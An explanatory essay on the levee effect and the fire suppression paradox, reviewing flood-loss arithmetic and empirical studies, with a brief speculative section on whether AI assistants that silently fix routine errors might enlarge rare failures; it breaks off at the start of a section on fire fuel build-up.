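# The levee effect, the wildfire suppression paradox, and AI that absorbs routine errors

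## Small losses, large losses and the question about AI

The levee effect is the tendency of flood protection to attract building to the land it protects, so that a flood too large for the protection does more damage than it would have done before. The idea goes back at least to the geographer Gilbert White's work of 1945, and some researchers call it the safe development paradox. The fire suppression paradox is the related idea that putting out a forest fire leaves fuel on the ground, which makes later fires harder to put out. In each case a defence prevents many small losses but may lead to larger ones. A similar question now arises about whether AI systems that catch people's everyday mistakes could also lead to larger losses.

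Rare disasters can get bigger even if total losses over many years do not rise. The two claims are easy to confuse, and explaining how they differ requires a few terms.

### The terms of risk

Hail falling on a parked car illustrates all of them. A *hazard* is the physical event that can do harm, in this case a hailstorm with stones of a given size. *Exposure* means the people and property the hazard can reach, which includes a car on the street but not one in an underground garage. *Vulnerability* is the share of the exposed value that the hazard destroys. If a storm takes $1,000 off the value of a $20,000 car, the car's vulnerability to that storm is 5%. Disaster specialists often use the word more broadly. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, it covers all the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or property more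 susceptible to harm. The share lost is the part of this broader meaning that can be used in a calculation.

That calculation gives the *expected annual loss*, the average loss per year, which weights each possible loss by its yearly probability. A storm that has a one-in-ten chance of striking each year, and costs the owner $1,000 when it does, has an expected annual loss of $100, although no actual year ever costs $100. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) multiplies three numbers, as set out in FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss*:

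expected annual loss = exposure × yearly frequency × share lost

For the car, this is $20,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = $100. When storms come in several sizes, the total is the sum of the products for each size. It can also include deaths and injuries if they have a dollar value. FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as $11.6 million of loss.

The *return period* is the average number of years between events of a given size or larger. It equals one divided by the yearly probability, so the one-in-ten hailstorm has a return period of ten years. Hydrologists dislike the popular term "100-year flood" because it suggests that such floods come on a schedule. *Floods*, a teaching page from the US Geological Survey, defines it as a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. A flood last year doesn't lower the chance of one this year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one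 such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if each year is independent of the rest. Hydrologists estimate the size of the 100-year flood from a river's record of yearly peak flows, which may cover only a few decades, and they revise the estimate as new floods enter the record.

A *design standard* is the largest event that engineers build a defence to withstand, often stated as a return period. If a carport roof is built to stop hailstones up to the size of a golf ball, that size is its design standard. *Residual risk* is the risk from events beyond the design standard and from failures of the defence itself. The car could still be damaged by hailstones the size of tennis balls, or by an ordinary storm on the day a rotten post gives way. The definition in *Disaster risk* (2017), from the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), adds that a society must keep its emergency services ready for residual risk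 even when its defences are good.

### What a levee does

A levee is a long bank, usually of earth, that runs along a river and keeps it off the land beside it. A dam, by contrast, runs across a river and stores water. Some levees have a concrete or steel floodwall on top, which adds height without widening the base. *The line between water and home* (Allen, 2026), written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, reports that more than 23 million people in the United States live and work behind levees.

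The land behind a levee stays dry as long as the river stays below the top and the levee holds. Water can rise over the top, which engineers call overtopping, or the levee can give way at a lower water level because of erosion, seepage, weak foundations or burrowing animals. FEMA's *What Is a Levee?* (2020) warns that a failure can be more catastrophic than if nobody had built the levee.

The usual American benchmark is the 100-year flood. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* says regulators chose it as a "fair balance" between protecting the public and overly strict rules. Federal rules generally don't require flood insurance behind a levee that meets this benchmark and has FEMA accreditation, though FEMA still strongly encourages people to buy it. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018)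 gives a typical range of flood protection standards of 100 to 1,000 years for many parts of Europe, the United States and Australia, and 500 to 10,000 years for the Netherlands. Most low-income countries have lower standards and therefore more frequent floods.

A made-up town shows how one of the two claims can be true without the other. It has 100 riverside houses worth $200,000 each and only two sizes of flood. The 10-year flood destroys 5% of the houses' value, or $1 million, and the 200-year flood destroys half, or $10 million. The expected annual loss is $100,000 from the smaller flood ($1 million × 0.1) plus $50,000 from the larger one ($10 million × 0.005). The town then builds a levee to the 100-year standard, which stops the smaller flood completely but makes no difference to the larger one. Losses after that depend on how many houses people build behind the levee.

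| Situation | Loss in the 200-year flood | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 houses, no levee | $10 million | $150,000 |
| 100 houses, levee | $10 million | $50,000 |
| 200 houses, levee | $20 million | $100,000 |
| 300 houses, levee | $30 million | $150,000 |
| 400 houses, levee | $40 million | $200,000 |

With 200 houses, the worst flood costs twice as much as it used to, but the town loses a third less per year on average than it did before the levee. Average yearly losses exceed their old level only if the town more than triples in size. These figures leave out the cost of the levee, the benefit of living in the new houses, and any flood losses those households would have suffered elsewhere. The size of a single loss also matters. A town that can absorb a $1 million loss every ten years may not be able to absorb $20 million in one night, and Di Baldassarre and colleagues raise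 the possibility that some rare floods do more damage than a society can recover from.

### What firefighters do in the first hours

Firefighters call the first action against a new wildfire the *initial attack*. In Canada's northern forests, a ground crew of four to seven people typically carries it out. They work along the fire's edge, putting out flames with pumps and hoses and breaking up vegetation the fire could spread into. They try to contain the fire while it is small because a longer edge takes more time to close off. For the same reason, the US Wildland Fire Service told the Associated Press, it moves crews, engines and aircraft in advance to the places where fires are most likely (ABC News, *Busy wildfire season tests US fire bosses as they juggle resources*, 2026). The Trump administration now wants crews to put out all new fires quickly (Scripps News, *'Full suppression'*, 2026).

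Crews quickly put out most wildfires in North America, as Reimer, Thompson and Povak note. How often this initial attack succeeds depends somewhat on the definition of success. *A comparative analysis of wildfire initial attack containment objectives and modelling strategies* (Korkola, Wheatley and colleagues, 2024) applies eight definitions to the records of 26,171 fires that crews attacked in Ontario between 1990 and 2019. Ontario's own definition requires crews to contain the fire by 1 p.m. the next day or keep it to 4 hectares, and 98% of the fires met it. Only 79% met the strictest definition, which allows no growth after the crew arrives. The few fires that escape account for a significant part of the area burned and dramatically raise the cost of firefighting.

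### Four things that can happen when small harmful events go away

People may put more at risk, as in the usual form of the levee effect. Land that no longer floods every few years becomes a reasonable place to build, and exposure grows. Di Baldassarre and colleagues separate this from ordinary growth. Population and the economy determine how much a region builds, while the levee draws new buildings closer to the river.

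Putting out small fires may let fuel build up. A small fire burns dead wood and undergrowth, but if a crew puts it out, that material stays and more is added each year. A later fire on the same ground is then more likely and more intense. The hazard itself grows, even if nobody builds houses nearby.

Protection may also stop all but the worst events. Firefighters can put out a mild fire much more easily than an extreme one, so the fires that go on to burn are mostly extreme. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They distinguish its direct, immediate effect from the indirect, later effect of fuel build-up. Suppose that nine fires would each burn 10 hectares and a tenth fire would burn 1,000, for an average of 109 hectares. If crews put out the nine as soon as they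 start, the average fire size rises to 1,000 hectares, although the big fire is no bigger and the total area burned has fallen slightly.

Finally, people may forget how to prepare for floods, or never learn. A family whose cellar floods every few years keeps the freezer upstairs and knows when to move the car. After twenty dry years behind a levee, these habits fade, and new neighbours never had them. Vulnerability then rises, meaning that the next flood destroys a larger share of what it reaches.

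These mechanisms are separate, and a case may show one without the others. A levee can attract new houses without causing anything like fuel to build up, since the water it keeps out flows downstream, where it may well raise the risk for somebody else. Fuel can also build up in a forest where nobody lives. Kreider and colleagues isolated the suppression bias in a computer simulation. They gave each set of fires identical weather, fuel and terrain and changed only how hard crews fought them, so fuel build-up could not explain the difference in results. Living behind a defence does not always make people careless, either. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite studies from Germany and France in which households in protected areas took more precautions than households in unprotected ones, or more often had flood insurance, though the insurance finding reflects how the German insurance system works.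 Evidence for one mechanism is therefore weak evidence for the rest. The remedies also differ. For example, limiting construction behind a levee does not help people who have forgotten how to prepare for a flood.

### The question about AI

AI systems can remove small harmful events too. An *absorbed error* is a mistake that an AI system prevents or corrects before the person or organisation feels its consequences. For example, a novice programmer might write a script to add up a shop's daily sales and forget that the sales file will be empty on some days. Without help, the script crashes on the first public holiday, and she spends an evening finding out why. A coding assistant that repairs the faulty line as she types saves her that evening. We can't tell from this benefit whether thousands of such repairs, across many programmers, make some larger failure more likely or more damaging later,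 or how they would do so. Novices might take charge of more important systems than they could run alone. Flaws that no person has looked at might accumulate in the code. The bugs that remain might mostly be the hardest to find, and novices might not know how to look for them. Or the assistant might simply lower losses, as the levee did in the town that stayed at 100 houses. Even if rare software failures became larger, we would need a further argument to show that total losses had risen.

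## How a levee can raise flood losses

In the 1930s, Gilbert White, then a young geographer in Washington, reviewed the federal government's plans for flood control. Nearly all of them relied on dams, levees and changes to river channels, which White thought was too narrow an approach. He wrote in his dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods* (finished in 1942 and published by the University of Chicago in 1945), that floods are "acts of God" but "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people choose to build on land that rivers flood. *Gilbert F. White*, a memoir by a longtime colleague (Kates, 2011), describes the places White compared. Some towns dug themselves out of the mud every few years, while people elsewhere had adapted to flooding. Pittsburgh shopkeepers who prepared for high water lost little, and Montana ranchers cut more hay after a flood had soaked their fields.

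White proposed that governments compare eight kinds of adjustment to floods by their full costs and benefits to society. They could raise the land, manage land upstream to reduce runoff, or build levees and reservoirs. They could also plan emergency defences and evacuations, make buildings harder to damage, keep floodplains for uses that floods hardly harm, pay relief to victims, or offer insurance. White counted New Orleans, where business carried on behind a levee while the river stood high above the streets, among the wise adjustments, but he objected to relying on levees alone. In the introduction to an oral history interview with White, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds most large federal flood defences, credits him with showing that such structures can increase damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them.

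White returned to the subject in the 1950s with five colleagues. They found that average yearly flood losses in the United States had kept rising even though the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936, according to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*. The protection didn't necessarily cause the rise, since a growing country has more to lose in any flood. People were also building on floodplains long before the federal programme. The scientist WJ McGee complained in 1891 that they had "rushed into" the flood's path.

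### From dry land to a higher levee

The levee effect begins with a real reduction in flood losses. Suppose that floods cost the owner of a $200,000 riverside house an average of $2,500 a year, mostly through small floods that come every decade or so. A levee stops the small floods, and the average falls to $500. In *A Normative Exploration of the Link Between Development, Economic Growth*, the World Bank economist Hallegatte (2017) treats expected flood losses as an addition to the interest rate on whatever people build in a risky place. The levee cuts that addition from 1.25% of the house's value per year to 0.25%. Projects that would have lost money on the floodplain can now make a profit.

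Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeat sales of the same American homes and found that levees raised home values by 3–4% in the areas they protect. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed neighbourhoods for decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which began the country's largest levee-building programme. House prices rose in protected neighbourhoods relative to those outside, but population density rose or fell depending on how they set up the analysis. A flood destroys buildings and their contents but usually leaves the land, so a higher price for a plot does not raise exposure until somebody builds on it.

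People often build on the land behind a levee. In *Private investment and government protection*, Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006) write that investment in the valley behind Missouri's Monarch levee "skyrocketed" after engineers raised it to withstand the 500-year flood. But some of the building behind a levee would have happened without it. Di Baldassarre and colleagues separate the levee effect from this ordinary growth by counting only the building that the levee drew closer to the river. Suppose 400 houses go up behind a new levee in a decade, and 100 of them would have been built there anyway. The levee effect is then 300 houses, but comparing the land before and after the levee would overstate it as 400.

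A before-and-after comparison can also miss houses that the levee attracted, because developers may build them before the levee exists. White's group found that developers put up buildings on floodplains as soon as the government announced new works.

People who no longer see small floods have less reason to prepare for large ones. Di Baldassarre and colleagues report a survey in northeastern Italy in which residents rated statements about local flood defences from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the defences made villagers feel safe scored 4.49 on average, and the statement that they eliminated the possibility of serious damage scored 3.92. The second belief is more worrying because people who hold it have no reason to keep sandbags or buy insurance. However, a survey taken at one time can't show whether the same people were better prepared before the defences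 were built.

More buildings then strengthen the case for a higher levee. Kousky and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Let *K* be the value of the property, *p* the probability that it escapes loss, and *c(p)* the cost of providing that much protection. The government wants to minimise the sum of expected losses and protection costs:

(1 − *p*)*K* + *c*(*p*)

A levee builder should add protection until the next small improvement costs as much as it saves, or *c′*(*p*) = *K*, where *c*(*p*) is the cost of protection level *p* and *K* is the value of the property behind the levee. If that property is worth $1 billion, one extra percentage point of protection saves $10 million, so an upgrade that provides it for $15 million isn't worth buying. If the property doubles in value to $2 billion, the same upgrade saves $20 million and is worth buying. The Army Corps of Engineers has to show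 that the benefits of its projects exceed their costs, so new building can get a previously rejected levee approved. New residents also lobby for protection.

The higher levee makes the land safer again, and the process can repeat. Kousky and colleagues point out that it may have more than one stable outcome. A low levee with few buildings behind it can be stable, and so can a high levee with many. In both cases, the government and investors have each made the right choice given what the other has done, yet one outcome may be much worse for society than the other. An official who considers only small changes won't discover this difference.

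Builders can exploit the government's predictable response. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, in a passage that Ouazad and Kahn quote. Suppose it would be best for nobody to live on a certain floodplain, but once houses stand there it is worth protecting them. If people know this, they build the houses and the Corps builds the levee. The government cannot credibly promise never to build one, because it will want to break that promise. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that could not bind itself to a long-term plan built a substantially larger levee system than one that could, and drew three to four times as many people onto the floodplain.

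Raising levees did not always stop the next flood. The New Republic's *Can Floods Be Prevented*, written after the Mississippi flood of 1927, complained that the authorities had raised the levees after every bad flood, and that the next one had almost always broken through or gone over them.

### How much growth cancels the benefit

To find out whether the levee raises losses on average, we still need to compare the growth in property with the losses the levee prevents.

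Suppose property worth $100 million stands on a floodplain. A moderate flood has a yearly probability of 0.1 and destroys 10% of the property. A great flood has a yearly probability of 0.005 and destroys 50%. The expected annual loss is:

- moderate flood: $100 million × 0.1 × 0.10 = $1 million
- great flood: $100 million × 0.005 × 0.50 = $0.25 million
- total: $1.25 million

A levee that stops the moderate flood but not the great one cuts the expected annual loss from $1.25 million to $0.25 million. The expected loss returns to its old level only when the value of the property has grown fivefold, to $500 million. If the value doubles, the great flood destroys $100 million instead of $50 million, but the expected annual loss is $0.5 million, 60% less than before the levee.

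The break-even point depends on how much of the original loss came from floods the levee can stop. Here the moderate flood caused four-fifths of the loss, so a lot of new building can occur before it cancels the levee's benefit. In the town of 100 houses described earlier, smaller floods caused two-thirds of the loss, and a tripling was enough to cancel the benefit. Where rare, large floods cause nearly all the loss, a levee that stops only small floods helps little, and a little new building could cancel the benefit.

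We should also count only the growth that the levee caused. Suppose the town's property would have reached $150 million without a levee and reaches $200 million with one. The levee then reduces the average annual loss from $1.875 million to $0.5 million, or by 73%. The great flood now destroys $100 million, but it would have destroyed $75 million without the levee, so the levee is responsible for $25 million of that loss.

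### What the example leaves out

The imaginary levee never breaks in a moderate flood. Real levees can, and Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*, add earthquakes, age and poor maintenance to the causes described earlier. A breach can do more harm than having no levee because the water arrives suddenly and people have less time to move themselves or their belongings. The example also assumes that people stay as well prepared as they were. Relaxing either assumption lowers the break-even point, as these invented figures show:

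| Assumption | Expected annual loss per $100 million of property | Growth that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | $1.25 million | – |
| Levee always stops the moderate flood | $0.25 million | 5 times |
| Same levee, but people prepare less and the great flood destroys 75% | $0.375 million | 3.3 times |
| Levee breaks in one moderate flood out of ten, and the breach destroys 50% | $0.75 million | 1.7 times |

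A badly maintained levee is therefore a much bigger problem than the simple example suggests. In the last row, losses exceed their old level even if property only doubles.

Deaths can also change the answer. New Orleans, White's example of a wise adjustment, flooded during Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, largely because levees failed. About 80% of the city was underwater, and Kousky and Zeckhauser report that more than a thousand people died. Suppose that the great flood in our example would have killed 5 people before the levee, but kills 20 after the town has doubled and forgotten how to evacuate. If each death is valued at $11.6 million, the figure FEMA uses, the levee raises the expected annual loss from property and deaths together from $1.54 million to $1.66 million, even though it still reduces property losses by 60%.

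A levee may also increase flooding elsewhere. It keeps the river from spreading across its floodplain, and engineers often straighten the channel at the same time, which makes the water flow faster. Auerswald and colleagues explain that faster flow raises the flood's peak downstream. One project may add little, but the effects of many along the same river accumulate. Bradt and Aldy found that this extra risk lowered the value of homes near leveed areas by 1–5%. Di Baldassarre and colleagues mention "levee wars", in which neighbouring districts or landowners build ever higher levees and leave other areas at greater risk. A calculation that covers only the protected side would leave out these losses, along with the loss of benefits that small floods used to provide, such as fertile silt and places for young fish to grow.

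The value of using the land can outweigh the added flood losses. In the basic example, a second $100 million of property adds $0.25 million to the expected annual loss. If a port earns $1 million a year more beside the river than it would on a hill, building it there is a good decision even though the next great flood will be more expensive. Allowing such development is often one reason for building a levee. White's group accepted that new building on a floodplain could be justified if the occupants understood the risk and did not increase the danger to others.

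### Moral hazard and risk compensation

*Moral hazard* means that people take more risk because somebody else will pay part of the loss. It often accompanies the levee effect, but the levee effect can occur without it. In the earlier example, the levee cuts the average yearly flood loss on a $200,000 house from $2,500 to $500. A buyer who must pay for all flood damage herself, and who values the riverside site at $800 a year more than a safe one, will stay away before the levee is built and move in afterward. Another buyer, who values the site at only $400 a year more, should stay away even with the levee. But if he expects the government to cover half of any damage, his own average loss is $250 a year, and he moves in. Taxpayers cover the other $250, and his decision leaves society $100 a year worse off.

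Governments find it hard to refuse flood relief. An article in The Conversation about floods in Australia describes how developers profit from building on flood-prone land and then pass the risk to the people who buy the houses. Those buyers reasonably assume that the council has checked the site, and they are entitled to public help when a flood comes. A flood devastated the town of Lismore even though it had a 10-metre levee and plenty of experience with floods.

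Hallegatte shows that losses per disaster can grow without any of this. In his model, a perfectly informed planner decides how much to build in risky and safe places and how much to spend on protection, and no one can shift losses onto others. As the economy grows, the planner buys more protection but also puts a larger share of buildings and equipment at risk, so disasters become rarer but more destructive. Average losses also rise, faster than income in poor countries and more slowly than income in rich ones. *Infrastructure and economic growth* applies the model to New Orleans, where the best achievable plan still has a 2.2% chance of disaster each year, or about one every 45 years, with a predicted loss of around $30 billion each time. The model is very simplified, and real planners are not perfectly informed, but the result does mean that a record flood loss alone does not prove that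 anyone behaved foolishly.

*Risk compensation* means that people become less careful because they are better protected. A family that has lived by the river for years might turn its cellar into a bedroom after the levee is built. This makes the house more vulnerable, but it need not involve moral hazard, since the family pays for any damage. The levee effect can happen without risk compensation, because exposure grows if a hundred new families move in, even if each is as careful as the old residents. The economists Ouazad and Kahn use the idea more broadly, calling the movement of people into leveed areas a "Spatial Peltzman" effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

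Charging homeowners the full price of their flood risk would prevent only some of the damage. It would deter the buyer who values the riverside site at $400 a year, but the one who values it at $800 would still move in.

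## How far the evidence supports the levee effect

Several American studies show that building often speeds up behind a new levee, although they differ on how much and for how long. Much less evidence supports the further claim that total flood losses end up higher, and a European record that starts in 1950 is mostly evidence against it.

Researchers cannot observe the same floodplain both with and without its levee, so they compare it with a substitute, such as the surrounding county, a similar place without a levee, or a computer model of the river. Their results depend a good deal on which substitute they choose.

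### Building behind American levees

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the broadest American measurement of the levee effect in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. They used thousands of levee systems from the Army Corps of Engineers' National Levee Database and about 70 years of yearly land-cover maps from the US Geological Survey. Urban land grew faster after levee construction in some counties and more slowly in others, and in a few the curve was so uneven that the data looked doubtful. They therefore lined up the levees by construction year, added together the urban land behind them, and found that it grew 62% faster after construction than before.

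The comparison group was the counties that contain the levees. Growth accelerated more in the protected floodplains than in those counties, but part of the 62% may still be ordinary growth.

This comparison accounts for anything that raised growth across a whole county, such as a new factory or a national housing boom, but not for why one piece of land got a levee and another didn't. Shirai (2022), in *Essays in Infrastructure Economics*, describes how federal planners in the 1930s favoured projects that covered more people, followed recent severe floods or had potential for development. A town that plans to expand over flat land by the river has reason to ask for a levee first, and some of that land would have been developed without one. The 62% is therefore an association, and the causal effect could be much smaller.

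A lesser problem is that the database leaves out many of the country's smaller levees, according to Eos' *Algorithm Detects Thousands of Missing Levees from U.S. Database*. Some of the land counted as unprotected therefore has a levee, which would make the measured difference too small. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* also notes that the study measured the spread of towns, not the risk of flooding.

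### The reversal since the late 1970s

The association weakened over time and then reversed from the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues suggest that regulation may be the reason, and the dates fit. Federal flood insurance began in 1969 as a voluntary program, and after 1973 the law required it for floodplain homes with federally backed mortgages. To take part, towns had to regulate building on their floodplains. Such rules can work. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (2022) compares land on either side of regulatory boundaries in Florida and finds less new building in the high-risk areas and a larger share of new houses on raised foundations.

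However, the federal rules apply to land that FEMA maps as high-risk, and land behind an accredited levee is no longer mapped that way. If building becomes more expensive on the open floodplain but not behind the levee, builders will probably move behind the levee, which would strengthen the levee effect. If regulation reversed the effect, it must have done so in some other way, perhaps through state planning laws or stricter tests for new federal projects.

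Other explanations also fit the dates. Engineers may have protected the most promising land first, leaving poorer sites for later levees. The levees of the late 1970s may also have been an unusual group, since Ouazad and Kahn count 163 projects in the Flood Control Act of 1954 and only 23 in the equivalent act of 1974. A national trend can't separate these possibilities, but it might be possible to do so by comparing towns that have similar levees but adopted rules at different times.

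### Closer comparisons by economists

Economists have tried to get closer to cause and effect using *difference-in-differences*. They measure how much building changed in places that got a levee, and subtract the change over the same years in places that didn't. The method works if building would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the levees. In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) used it to estimate that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but faded.

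A 50% faster rate of building increases the total number of houses by less than 50%. If a town of 1,000 houses adds 30 a year with a levee instead of 20 without one, after three decades it has 1,900 houses instead of 1,600, so the levee has raised exposure by 19%. Even if the faster rate lasted forever, the town would never have more than 1.5 times as many houses as it would have had without the levee. In the invented examples earlier, it took three to five times as much property to cancel the benefit of a sound levee, and 1.7 times as much for a very unreliable one. An average effect of this size, though real, is therefore probably too small to raise total losses behind a decent levee, but some towns will be far above the average.

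Ouazad and Kahn's mixed results on population density come from two comparisons covering 1940 to 2010. Compared with other neighbourhoods in the same county, protected neighbourhoods gained people and housing for about four decades, then fell behind in 2000 and 2010. Compared with neighbourhoods just outside the protected area, those just inside it became denser over the whole period.

The economists prefer the comparison at the edge because neighbours on either side of the line have much in common. But when a family buys a house just inside the line instead of just outside, the protected side gains a household and the other side loses one, so the gap grows by two while the number of families near the river stays the same. The rise in house prices is also complicated to interpret. Near the edge, houses in protected neighbourhoods were worth 15–21% less than those across the line in 1940,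 so much of the later rise was catching up.

Shirai compared whole counties along 190 rivers that Army engineers had surveyed before the 1936 Act. He reweighted the counties so that those with and without levees looked alike beforehand, and checked that they had not already been diverging between 1900 and 1930. He found no clear evidence that levees raised population. He did not find the predicted increase in land value either, although the margin of error was wide. This need not contradict Georgic and Klaiber, because a family that moves from a hill to the riverside within one county adds to flood exposure but leaves the county's population unchanged. Shirai's result is evidence against the idea that a levee usually brings many new people to a region.

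Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, looked more closely at eight American cities, including Sacramento, Tulsa and Minot in North Dakota. He used tax records showing the location and construction date of individual homes, and again compared leveed with unleveed land before and after levee construction. Levees were associated with a rise in the value of residential buildings exposed to flooding. Longenecker also concludes that vulnerability rose, because accrediting a levee removes the requirement to buy flood insurance. In this report's terms, going without insurance changes who pays for flood damage but not how much damage occurs. His results therefore support the claim about exposure but don't show whether losses rose.

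### One levee district, house by house

A study of the Sny Island levee district, on the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri, comes closer to measuring losses. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes how the geologist Nicholas Pinter and four colleagues modelled floods with return periods of 2, 5, 100 and 400 years, with and without the levees, and allowed for the chance that the levees fail. They estimated that the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and some low-lying properties. Yet up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings faced a higher risk with the levees than without them.

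Both results can be true because a levee does not help everyone behind it equally. A field beside the river would flood every few years without the levee, so its owner gains a great deal. A house on slightly higher ground might rarely have flooded anyway, but is now exposed to flooding from a sudden breach. The count of buildings doesn't measure how much worse off each one is, and the district as a whole still gains much more than it loses.

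In the model, Hannibal, Missouri, which is outside the district, received up to 8 feet of additional water. Bradt and Aldy find that this kind of damage to neighbours falls more heavily on poorer households.

The Sny study is evidence about levee failure more than about the levee effect, though levee critics often cite it. The researchers asked what would happen to the district's buildings with and without the levees, not whether the levees had attracted those buildings. Pinter himself considers levees a good choice where buildings are concentrated, valuable and already there. He considers Natomas, on the edge of Sacramento, a mistake because developers put up billions of dollars' worth of buildings on largely empty floodplain after the levee went in.

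### New Orleans

New Orleans is the standard example of the levee effect. Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in September 1965, and Congress approved a new system of hurricane levees and floodwalls within weeks. Over the following decades, developers built suburbs on drained marsh in the east of the city and in neighbouring Jefferson Parish. The system was still unfinished when Katrina overwhelmed it in 2005. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022) notes that elderly people were the most vulnerable.

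In New Orleans, flood protection was followed by building on low ground and then by catastrophe, as the theory predicts. But the city's population fell by nearly a quarter while its defences were improving, from about 628,000 in the 1960 census to about 485,000 in the 2000 census. The population did grow in some of the lowest districts and in the suburbs. It is unknown how many of those people would have lived somewhere safer without the levees, and a single city provides no comparison group.

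Bad engineering also explains part of the disaster. Several floodwalls along the city's drainage canals collapsed before the water reached their tops. These collapses would have flooded the older neighbourhoods behind the walls even if nobody had built new suburbs. Katrina is good evidence that a rare levee failure can cause enormous losses. To show that the levees raised average losses, we would also have to count the damage they prevented during every smaller storm and high river, and estimate where people would have lived without them.

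After Katrina, the federal government spent more than $14 billion on a stronger flood protection system for New Orleans, built to a 100-year standard. The system kept the storm surge out of the city during Hurricane Ida in 2021. People have not rushed to move into the area it protects. The 2020 census counted about 384,000 residents in the city, some 100,000 fewer than in 2000.

### The Netherlands and the rest of Europe

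The Netherlands is hard to reconcile with the claim that levees raise total losses. A North Sea storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. The Dutch responded with dams, storm barriers and higher dikes, and designed parts of the coastal defences to withstand a 10,000-year flood. Millions of people and much of the country's economy are on low land behind these defences, as the levee effect would predict. But losses have stayed low. Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, list the Netherlands among the four countries that suffered most of Europe's coastal flood damage since 1950, and that damage was concentrated in the 1950s and 1960s.

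Very high standards make this possible. If a defence cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the property behind it has to grow a hundredfold before average losses from that kind of disaster return to their old level. Still, 73 quiet years are a weak test of protection against such rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophic coastal flood were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what a 10,000-year standard allows, the Dutch would still have had a 93% chance of seeing none since 1953. Their record shows that strong defences can stop moderate floods for generations while a dense population lives behind them. It doesn't show how much damage a flood will do when one gets past the defences, and with so much property in its way, the damage could be huge.

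Paprotny and colleagues studied 1,729 floods in 37 European countries between 1950 and 2020. They modelled each flood as it happened, and then again with one factor held at its 1950 level. The difference is their estimate of what that factor did. For economic losses, the results were:

| What changed after 1950 | Effect on economic losses |
|---|---|
| Regional economic growth | +270% |
| Local land use and the mix of industries | +6% |
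| Climate | +8% |
| Reservoirs, land use and water demand upstream | +4% |
| Flood protection | −14% to −21% (range across deaths, people affected and economic losses) |
| Vulnerability | −63% |

Growth alone would have nearly quadrupled European flood losses, but lower vulnerability cut them by almost two-thirds. If the two effects multiply, losses end up about 1.4 times as high as they would have been without either change (3.7 × 0.37). Losses rose from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the most recent decade, but fell to about a third of their earlier level as a share of the economy. Deaths fell nearly fivefold.

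The table's row for local land use and the mix of industries matters most here, because it comes closest to measuring the levee effect. These changes added only 6% to economic losses and 1% to the number of people affected. The row is an imperfect test, because it combines protected and unprotected land and includes changes in the kinds of businesses that flood. Many European levees are also much older than 1950 and had already drawn people in by then. *Effective adaptation to rising flood risk* (Jongman, 2018) cites an estimate that the urban area exposed to flooding in Europe grew by 1,000% over 150 years.

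The study probably understates what levees achieved, because it leaves out floods that better defences prevented. Its estimates of protection and vulnerability also come from a statistical model, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Gains from flood protection seem to have stalled since the 1980s, and Paprotny says in the University of Potsdam's *70 years of data show adaptation reducing Europe's flood losses* (2025) that adaptation in general has progressed more slowly over the past 20 years. If exposure keeps growing while vulnerability stops falling, losses relative to the economy could start to rise again.

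### Places and floods with little research

Most of the research on the levee effect covers rivers in rich countries. Breen and colleagues reviewed 42 articles from 2000 to 2021. Of these, 69% dealt only with river floods, 17% only with coastal floods and 14% with both. Yet the population at risk from coastal floods in North America grew by 13.3% between 1970 and 2010, while the population at risk from river floods fell slightly. Twenty-five of the articles looked at cases in the United States, ten in Italy and six in Bangladesh, the only poor country with more than a few.

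The reviewers found their articles by searching in English for "levee effect", "safe development paradox" and "safety dilemma". A researcher who expects to find the effect is more likely to use those terms than one who measures flood losses and finds that they fell. The growing number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how common the effect is.

Global comparisons are hard to interpret because richer places can buy better levees. In *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that economic output per square kilometre grew 4.51 times as much between 2000 and 2020 in regions with at least 100-year protection as in regions with less than 10-year protection. They attribute this to the levee effect. But fast-growing cities can also afford higher levees, so the growth may equally have led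 to the protection. In the same study, floodplain population density grew faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, even though poorer countries usually have weaker defences.

Breen and colleagues cite research in Bangladesh which found that population density had risen greatly in areas with flood protection, and that death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in areas with less protection. These findings fit the levee effect, including its prediction of greater harm, but they come from one year's floods in one country.

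Elsewhere, people have moved onto floodplains with little protection. *Rapid urban growth in flood zones* reports that the area of settlements facing the highest flood hazard grew by 122% worldwide between 1985 and 2015, compared with 85% for settlements in general. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 82% of the new building in these highest-hazard zones. Cheap land, jobs and a shortage of safer sites can draw people to a river even where there is no levee.

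## How putting out small fires builds up fuel

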